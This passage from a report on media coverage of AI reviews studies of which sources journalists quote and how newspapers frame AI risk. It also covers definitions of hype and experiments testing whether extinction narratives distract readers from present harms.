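| A field other than computer science | 4.8 | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Being a woman | 0.2 (could be chance) | 4.1 |
| Each extra citation | 1.00 (could be chance) | 1.00 (could be chance) |

The multipliers for company work are imprecise, but every version of the calculation gives a big gap. The standard errors imply 95 per cent ranges of roughly 11 to 108 for the UK and 9 to 48 for the US. In simple averages, without any model, academics with company jobs are about 8 times ahead of the others in the UK and 11 times ahead in the US.

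The cause of the gap is less clear. Large technology companies have busy press offices, and one journalist told the team that they received at least one email mentioning AI every day. But companies had also been hiring prominent academics, so some people may have been hired because they were already well known. Some company employees were also in the news for their own work. A report that DeepMind has built something will name its head, Demis Hassabis, whether or not anyone has asked his opinion. Hassabis also had an academic email address on Google Scholar. The search could not distinguish between these cases. It also found hundreds of mentions of the mathematician Alan Turing, whom the team removed from the list because he had died 65 years earlier.

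Citation counts are also only a rough guide to who should be in the news. Google Scholar counts citations from every field, so it favours textbook authors and physicists who publish in teams of hundreds. This may partly explain why citations are not linked to news mentions.

Brennen and colleagues also interviewed 17 British technology journalists, who gave convincing explanations for the concentration. Finding a new source takes time, and the person may not give a usable quote. One journalist said that reporters who find somebody with "a plausible manner" tend to stick with them for too long. A tabloid reporter admitted to rewriting quotes from other outlets' articles, so an academic who appears once may then appear in several stories without being interviewed again. The same habits would explain why Andrew Rogoyski and Andrew Lensen keep returning in expert reactions, although neither works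 for a large AI company.

Women made up 6 per cent of the academics and received 6.7 per cent of the mentions. Their share was 11.4 per cent in the US and 1.4 per cent in the UK. There were eight women in one group and ten in the other, so one or two well-known people could account for the difference.

### Experts who speak for a network

A Quebec-based team collected 7,244 articles on AI from five Canadian publications, two of them in French, for the years 2012 to 2021. The team used software to pick out the names of people and organisations, and interviewed 14 journalists. The full report is Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues' *Entraîner l'actualité* ("Training the News").

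Here too, a few people dominated. Yoshua Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles, about one in every 21. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) reported in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* that only a handful of politicians and technology leaders appeared more often than Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and two other Canadian AI figures. The most mentioned critic was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions. No researcher the team classed as critical of AI appeared more than 40 times. One journalist asked who could be better to talk about AI "than the one who is actually making it".

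The team answered that the people making AI in Canada also had a stake in it. The federal government had launched a national AI strategy in 2017 and committed more than $1 billion of public money. Leading computer scientists ran institutes that received some of this money and sat on bodies that distributed it, and some split their time between a publicly funded laboratory and a company such as Meta. The team argued that these scientists spoke to reporters both as experts and as spokespeople for this network. Newspapers seldom wrote about the funding, and none of the journalists interviewed treated these close ties as a controversy.

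A declaration form can record a grant or a board seat, but not the interest that a computer scientist who has spent thirty years on neural networks has in their success. Reporters can't avoid this interest by calling someone else, because nearly everyone with contributory expertise in machine learning shares it. They could at least mention an expert's public funding, as they would mention funding from a company.

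The team's account of what such experts say is less persuasive. Dandurand and colleagues wrote in April 2023 that Bengio, Hinton and another leading computer scientist "advocate for the development and deployment of AI" when reporters interview them. The following month, Bengio and Hinton signed the statement on extinction, and Bengio had already signed a letter calling for a six-month pause. The team argued that the pause letter directed attention to a distant future and made "responsible" AI look good by contrast. That may be partly true, but if both praise for AI and alarm about it promote the network, nothing these scientists could tell a reporter would count against the theory.

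### Named, quoted or writing the story

Searching for names finds everyone a newspaper mentions. Communication researchers use "standing" to mean having a voice in the news, rather than only being talked about. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) measured both mentions and standing in the same articles.

The study covered one quality paper and one tabloid from each of four countries: the *Wall Street Journal* and *New York Post*, the *Guardian* and *Sun*, *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Bild*, and the Swiss *Tages-Anzeiger* and *Blick*. The articles ran from November 2020 to November 2022, ending two weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Eleven trained coders read them and kept 1,588, excluding those that mentioned AI only in passing. The coders recorded who offered each interpretation of AI. Separately, software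 identified the named people and organisations that were the subject of a sentence.

| Who speaks | Coders | Coders, leaving out journalists | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | – | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 36% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 31% | 20.8% |
| Experts who are not scientists | 6.3% | 17% | Almost none |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 9% | 32.8% |

The software ranked politicians as the most prominent participants in the debate, but the coders found that politicians rarely expressed an opinion. A sentence such as "the prime minister visited an AI laboratory" has a politician as its subject but doesn't report the politician's views. The software also missed most journalists, who rarely name themselves in their own stories. The lists of names from Canada and, to some extent, the 2019 mentions have the same weakness. They are good evidence of who is prominent, but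 weaker evidence of whose views on AI reached readers.

The coders found that reporters did most of the interpreting themselves, as Sean Mitchell did in IT Brief. Among everyone else, business and science had nearly equal shares, so Zai and colleagues dropped their prediction that business would lead and scientists would have much less of a voice. Scientists' share was well above the 17 per cent that Brennen and Nielsen had found for academics, but the two studies cover different outlets and count different things, so this doesn't establish that academics' share grew.

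### The counts since ChatGPT

Later counts also put industry well ahead. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Tech Policy Press), Barakat (2024) analysed a sample of *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024. She found that 67 per cent of the people quoted and 61 per cent of those mentioned worked in the commercial technology industry. In *Selective Perspectives*, a summary of the same research, she put civil society organisations at 6 per cent of those quoted, which leaves 27 per cent for academics, government and everyone else. Barakat doesn't give the number of articles in either piece, so readers can't judge how much of industry's lead might be due to chance, though a lead that large over all other groups combined is unlikely to disappear in a larger sample.

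Barakat also looked at who gets called an "expert". *Times* reporters called people in the industry "AI experts" but described a professor at Berkeley as an "outside expert", and she took this to mean that the newspaper regards company staff as the real authorities. It is at least as likely that "outside" meant the professor had no part in the work under discussion, which may make readers trust the professor more. Her evidence is stronger for an article that named industry figures as experts but did not name the academics and civil society groups who disagreed with them.

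The available count for 2025 comes from Carma, a media-monitoring company that sells such analysis to businesses. For *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), its analysts evaluated 12,000 articles from 500 major outlets in 37 markets. Chief executives made up 43 per cent of the leading groups of commentators. Among AI company leaders, Sam Altman had 33 per cent of the coverage, Elon Musk 27 per cent and Dario Amodei 4 per cent. Carma doesn't explain how it defined a commentator, and seems to have counted people who made the news along with those who commented on it. Amodei's share would probably be higher for 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and he called for a slowdown.

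| Study | Outlets and period | What it counted | Industry | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six UK outlets, eight months | Unique sources | 33% | 17% |
| Dandurand and colleagues | Five Canadian publications, 2012–2021 | Names | No share given | No share given |
| Zai and colleagues | Eight newspapers in four countries, 2020–2022 | Speakers who interpret AI, leaving out journalists | 36% | 31% (scientists) |
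| Barakat | *New York Times*, January–March 2024 | People quoted | 67% | 27% at most |
| Carma | 500 outlets in 37 markets, 2025 | Groups of commentators | 43% (chief executives) | No share given |

The table can't show whether industry's share really doubled between 2018 and 2024, because the figures come from different kinds of outlets. The *Times* is an American paper that covers technology companies as a business story, while Zai and colleagues' sample includes four tabloids and four German-language papers. To measure change, researchers would have to code the same outlets by the same rules in different years.

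### Employer is a poor guide to expertise

These studies sort people mainly by where they work. For a reporter choosing a commentator on AI risk, field matters more, and people in the same field often work for different kinds of organization. A researcher who tests whether models deceive their users counts as industry at Anthropic, as civil society at the Center for AI Safety and as an academic at Oxford. Hinton's classification changed when he left Google in 2023, although his expertise stayed the same. None of the studies in the table counts AI safety researchers, ethicists and company staff separately. Zai and colleagues thought that most of the scientists in their sample came from computer science, but they had not recorded disciplines and said their data couldn't confirm this.

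*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) recorded the disciplines of people who wrote opinion pieces about AI in Sweden. The study searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were actually about AI. Three readers with doctorates, in economics, computer science and political science, divided up the articles and marked each one as having no central argument about risk, a short-term risk or a long-term risk. Short-term risks were concrete, current problems such as biased facial recognition, and long-term risks were hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence.

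| Discipline of academic author | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0 | 13 | 2 |
| Social science | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Economics | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Philosophy | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuroscience | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All others | 2 | 5 | 4 |

In Bruinsma and colleagues' study of Sweden, no computer scientist wrote about long-term risk. They concluded that Swedish computer scientists don't want to focus on it, and that a few academics from other fields were doing most of the warning. One mathematician wrote all four pieces on long-term risk in one row of the study's table. The table seems to count authors rather than articles, so a piece with several authors would appear more than once, and there would be fewer articles than the figures suggest.

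This pattern is the reverse of the one in The Conversation's panel, where the two specialists in AI and computational intelligence were the ones who answered yes. Neither result is enough to establish a rule about how experts' fields relate to their opinions. The Swedish result may partly reflect a tendency Collins and Evans observed, that people one step away from a dispute become certain sooner than those inside it. It may also reflect who enjoys writing for newspapers. One of the researchers had co-written two of the opinion pieces, including one arguing that scare stories about AI conceal the real problems. She declared this, and other members of the team coded both articles.

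### Product stories and risk stories

These counts are hard to apply to AI risk, mainly because most AI news is about something else. Suppose a newspaper runs 80 stories about new products, each quoting one person from the company, and 20 stories about risk, each quoting one academic. Company staff would make up 80 per cent of its sources on AI and none of its sources on risk. Barakat's sample included a *Times* report on a lawsuit by Musk's company X against a group that researches online hate. The report quoted its chief executive on the group's right to do research, not on the risks of AI.

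A researcher studying commentary on AI risk would need to record, for each quote, the speaker's employer, field, role in the story and type of claim. In the *Daily Mail*'s story on the extinction statement, employer alone would show only that all four speakers were academics. Their roles differed, because David Krueger had signed the statement and the other three had not. Martyn Thomas, the most worried of those three, would be classified by claim type as commenting on present systems.

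The reaction cases appear at first to contradict the industry-led picture. There are 32 comments across the London roundup of May 2023, the three Australian press offices, The Conversation's panel, the centres' comments on emergent misalignment and New Zealand's Q&A on slowing AI, all by people with a post or title at a university, college or public research institute. Some of them had company ties, such as Lensen's consultancy and Aaron Snoswell's finished project for OpenAI. Brennen and colleagues would probably not have counted these as industry affiliation, because they required clear paid employment at a company and ignored small start-ups.

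Both findings can be true, because companies were making the news that the academics commented on. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement, Anthropic announced Mythos, and company leaders called for the slowdown. A study that counted every source in those stories would still find plenty of executives. Expert reactions are also a small part of AI news. The New Zealand centre issued seven roundups and Q&As on AI in almost three years, while Carma's analysts had 12,000 articles from a single year, so media centres could offer only academics and barely affect the totals. When reporters found commentators without a centre's help, the mix was more commercial. TechRadar quoted a security-company owner and a software executive, and Capital Brief asked advisers about Mythos.

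The 2018 picture of AI news as industry-led, with executives promoting products, also needs updating for stories about risk. By 2026, some executives were warning about their own technology. A count of sources by employer would not distinguish Amodei's plan to slow AI from a chatbot launch.

The Swedish opinion pieces are the closest these studies come to a count of who comments specifically on risk. Of the 42 articles that centred on a risk, academics wrote 22, company staff wrote 7, and the two groups co-wrote 5. Politicians wrote 3, none of them about long-term risk. Academics wrote 8 of the 11 articles on long-term risk and co-wrote 2 more with people from industry. This agrees with the reaction cases, but opinion editors choose largely from what people send them, so the figures partly measure who wanted to write about risk.

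## How AI news frames risk

A newspaper can quote the same executive in a hopeful story or a frightening one, so a count of sources shows little about how dangerous AI looks to readers. Other researchers have coded the stories for frame and tone. Critics of the press disagree about whether coverage is too uncritical or too negative. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* criticizes the press for contributing to hype, but also reports that many technologists privately complain of relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots".

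### Newspapers before ChatGPT

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) analysed a random sample of 399 of the 2,485 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence in five US newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. The sample was proportional to each paper's and each year's output, and three graduate students recorded each article's topics, risks, benefits and tone. Benefits appeared in 52.9 per cent of the articles and risks in 47.6 per cent, while nearly 29 per cent mentioned neither. Business was the main topic of more than a third.

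The students also rated how specifically each article discussed a risk or benefit. The five highest-scoring risks, including job losses, privacy and misuse, all scored higher than any benefit. Threats to human existence, which Chuan and colleagues coded separately, scored low. In 2023 Nello Cristianini complained that the signatories of the extinction statement named no route to extinction, and much the same complaint would have applied to American newspapers five years earlier.

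Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used software to group 3,098 articles into 14 clusters by similar vocabulary. The articles were published between January 2010 and May 2021 in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the technology sites *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. Nguyen and Hekman named each cluster as a frame, such as "A.I. & Healthcare" or "A.I. Weapons", after looking at its ten most prominent words. These clusters are closer to subjects than to frames in the usual sense, since a story about driverless cars would probably be in the same cluster whether the reporter admired or feared them.

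Nguyen and Hekman wrote a dictionary of words that signal four kinds of harm. About 55 per cent of the articles mentioned at least one. Data bias appeared in 30 per cent of all articles, surveillance in 24 per cent, cyber-crime or cyber-war in 20 per cent, and "information disorder", which covers fake news and misinformation, in 9 per cent. The coverage became more critical over the decade, and the two newspapers were slightly more negative than the two technology sites. The dictionary had no entry for extinction or loss of control, so the study did not measure how often either came up.

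In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Three graduate students coded the articles. Benefits dominated in 46 per cent and costs in 37 per cent. Vicsek and colleagues nevertheless call the tone cautious, because grand promises were rare and reporters mostly wrote about products already in use. More than half of the articles mentioned technical shortcomings, but only five mentioned massive job losses and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

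The lead for benefits depends largely on the *Journal*, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles and was by far the most positive of the three newspapers. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would lead by only 42 per cent to 40.

The study's clearest result concerns sources with a stake in the AI product under discussion. Vicsek and colleagues count university researchers who are developing a tool among these sources, as well as the companies that sell one.

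| Sources in the article | Articles | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

An outside comment may make a story more critical, but a reporter who already doubts a product is also more likely to look for an outsider. Some stories with no interested source were presumably critical from the start. Reporters can also raise doubts themselves. When *New York Times* articles cited only people with a stake, costs still dominated in 38 per cent of them, compared with 7 per cent at the *Journal*. These percentages come from a few dozen articles at most, so they are uncertain.

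### Newspapers after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared 5,846 articles published before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used frame semantics, which links words to the kinds of situation they describe, so that "warned" signals a warning. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and warnings became up to three times as common. The researchers also noticed more references to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" with no further explanation, which makes it hard to sort coverage by type of risk.

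João Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of Groningen studied coverage of the same transition in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found a fascination with ChatGPT but also much tension and uncertainty. All three papers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. Magalhães and Smit call the shared message "open-ended technological inevitability", meaning that AI will certainly change everything but nobody knows how. Magalhães thinks this serves the technology companies, and that reporters should have given more space to people who want to resist AI altogether. His criticism applies to gloomy stories as well as cheerful ones, because a frightening article can also leave readers thinking that nobody could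 stop the technology.

None of these figures shows whether AI gets worse press than other subjects. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) covered 8,924 articles mainly about AI and included a comparison group of 4,000 that its search had caught but that were mainly about something else. The articles came from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and were dated January 2022 to September 2024. Two language models judged each article's tone and stated its moral.

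North American articles on AI had a 33.1 per cent chance of being negative, compared with 12.8 to 14.7 per cent in the other three regions. But North American articles on other subjects were even more negative, at 40.8 per cent. North American stories about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, though the gap shrank to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman allowed for the general difference in tone. Readers in the United States and Canada who find AI news grim are right, but their newspapers are grim about most other subjects too. English-language papers in China or the Middle East may differ from what most people there read.

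News articles that mention both AI and risk have become much more common. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles for those with at least one AI word and at least one risk word. Their share rose from 0.31 per cent in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, with a particularly sharp rise after 2022. The measure is loose, however, because the risk words include "fear", "crisis" and "instability". An article about investors' fear of an AI bubble would count, and so might one about a banking crisis that mentions a chatbot in passing.

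### Why the studies disagree about hype

Some of the disagreement comes from how each team selected and judged its articles.

| Study | Years | Which articles qualified | How the team judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | 2009–2018 | Any that mentioned "artificial intelligence" | Readers noted every risk and benefit |
| Nguyen and Hekman | 2010–2021 | Two mentions of AI in the text, or one in the title or summary | Software looked for risk words and scored the tone |
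| Vicsek and colleagues | 2021–2022 | AI in the title or first paragraph | Readers decided whether costs or benefits dominated |
| Piper and Pearman | 2022–2024 | AI among the article's three central topics | Language models rated the tone |

The years a study covers matter most. Vicsek and colleagues studied early 2022, a lull in their three newspapers' coverage of AI, which had peaked in 2019 and would surge again in 2023. Their finding that reporters were fairly sober about AI therefore can't be used to defend what the same newspapers printed a year later. A lenient search rule also brings in many articles that barely touch on AI, which helps to explain why so many in the study by Chuan and colleagues mentioned neither a risk nor a benefit.

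Researchers also mean different things by "hype". Vicsek and colleagues require both grandiose positive language and a rise in coverage, while others include exaggerated fears. A front-page warning of extinction is therefore hype under the broad definition but close to its opposite under the narrow one. *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of *Digital Journalism*, defines hype most broadly, as a pervasive system rooted in journalistic norms, digital media and the prestige of technical experts. This definition may well be useful, but nobody could measure hype in this sense by counting words in articles.

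The narrow definition also misses some uncritical coverage. If a reporter copies a company's account of its new product without using superlatives, no coder would mark the article as hype, even though it is the sort of story the Reuters Institute's title criticizes. So reporters can seldom use grandiose language and still be too trusting.

### One article, two coding schemes

The following invented news story has four sentences:

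> A group of AI researchers warned on Monday that future AI systems could escape human control and cause human extinction. They urged governments to limit the largest training runs. One developer replied that its latest model was already helping doctors find tumours earlier. A campaigner said the warning drew attention away from discrimination by software that employers use to screen job applicants.

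Nguyen and Hekman used a dictionary to analyze words. Bruinsma and colleagues, who coded the Swedish opinion pieces, instead asked whether a risk was part of an article's central argument or only mentioned in passing. Their rule was for opinion pieces but is easy to apply to a short news story.

| | Nguyen and Hekman's dictionary | Bruinsma and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| "human extinction" | No category | Central, so long-term risk |
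| "discrimination" | Data bias | A passing mention, so no code |
| Result | A story that mentions data bias | A story about long-term risk |

If a newspaper ran a hundred stories like this one, all of them would count as covering bias under the first scheme and none would under the second. The first scheme would count even the campaigner's complaint that nobody pays attention to discrimination as attention to discrimination.

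The classification of the story's tone is no more stable. Chuan and colleagues' coders would have found both risks and a benefit, and would probably have called the story mixed. Vicsek and colleagues' coders had to decide which side dominated, and would almost certainly have chosen costs.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected online news from six countries, including the United States, Britain and India, from January 2022 to October 2024. They used a language model to summarise the harms in each article and found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles. The model then sorted the harms into the seven categories of the AI Risk Repository, which MIT researchers had compiled from 56 earlier lists.

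One of the seven categories, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", includes both chatbots that give unreliable answers and AI that wipes out humanity. It appeared in 20.0 per cent of the American articles. That figure combines different subjects, because left-leaning outlets tended to write about weak safeguards and other technical failings, while right-leaning ones tended to write about mass harm, extinction or loss of control.

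The team also sorted news from 27 countries under another scheme with six categories of risk. Existential risk came fifth, just ahead of environmental risk. The MIT scheme groups environmental harm with jobs and inequality, and that category is the most common in American coverage. A risk's rank therefore depends partly on what researchers group with it.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an earlier study that proposed four narratives in AI news: existential risk, effective accelerationism (roughly, the view that faster development is good for humanity), immediate societal risks, and balanced risks. The last would suit articles that mix risks, but if coders put every mixed article there, they couldn't tell from the coding whether one risk was displacing another.

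### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The claim that extinction gets attention at the expense of existing harms is older than the 2023 statement. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb and colleagues interviewed experts who thought that stories about superintelligence might distract people from more pressing issues. Their complaint was mostly about science fiction and popular culture. It would have described the leading American newspapers poorly, since Vicsek and colleagues found the word "superintelligence" almost absent from them at about that time.

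The claim became much more prominent in 2023, when some commentators in the London roundup repeated it. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from that year as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff repeatedly argued in 2025 that fear of a superintelligent takeover distracts the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power in a few companies.

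*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Such talk is supposed to increase hype and investment, make technology executives more prominent in the debate, and lead companies to steer discussion towards the future. For each effect, the argument requires that it occurs, that talk of extinction causes it, and that it takes attention away from present harms. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms. But it also notes that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. Companies with products to sell have little choice but to address these harms, since customers will ask whether the chatbot is safe today.

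Newspaper coverage is a partial test of whether extinction is crowding out other risks, since crowding out should reduce coverage of those risks. In Sweden, Bruinsma and colleagues found that opinion pieces about both kinds of risk became more common after ChatGPT, with a larger increase for short-term risks. This is evidence against crowding out, though it comes from 74 opinion pieces in one country and ends in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement.

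The figures from Allaham and colleagues also count against a large effect. In the American articles, social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 37.3 per cent and malicious use in 31.1 per cent, compared with 20.0 per cent for the category that includes both extinction and ordinary technical failures. So even in a period that included the 2023 statement, extinction can't have been the main risk in the news. But Allaham and colleagues reported only one figure per category for the whole period. Present harms might have had even more coverage if nobody had mentioned extinction.

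A test over time would also need to distinguish the share of stories on each kind of risk from the number. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 stories about AI risk in one year, 10 on extinction and 90 on present harms. The next year it publishes 400, of which 100 are on extinction and 300 on present harms. The share for present harms has fallen from 90 to 75 per cent, which a critic could fairly call crowding out, but the number of stories about them has more than tripled. Coverage has grown so fast since 2022 that the share could easily be falling while the number rises. None of these studies reports both measures for the same newspapers before and after 2023.

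### Three experiments on readers

The best-known evidence comes from studies of readers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. All participants in the first and third experiments were American, while those in the second were half American and half British.

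Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a catastrophic threat, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in the writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

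Reading headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If these headlines distracted people from immediate harms, they should have lowered people's ratings of those harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
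| AI's capability (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Unlikely |
| AI's capability (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | Yes |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | Yes |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | Yes |
| Seriousness (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Seriousness (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | Yes |

The last column uses results that Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that a few would look statistically significant by chance.

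Only one of the six results, from the second experiment, supports the distraction claim. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would be less serious, but after correction the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, which was larger and asked each person about every outcome. Its participants thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

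The experiment is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people indifferent to bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about crowding out. Participants could rate every risk highly, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave something else off it. Another problem is that the control group read nothing. If extinction stories replace others, their readers miss articles about biased hiring software, so the more relevant comparison is with the group that read about immediate harms. Five headlines in one sitting may also have a different effect from three years of them.

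The paper's title claims more than the study's design can support. Hoes was more careful in a press release from the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, saying that people can discuss long-term risks without necessarily becoming less alert to current ones.

Whittaker and Zuboff's version of the claim is partly about regulators, and neither the experiments nor the newspaper counts provide much evidence on that part. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the question as contested. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms. To test this, researchers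 would need records showing, for example, how a ministry divided its staff between biased hiring software and tests of the most advanced models, and whether that division changed after May 2023.
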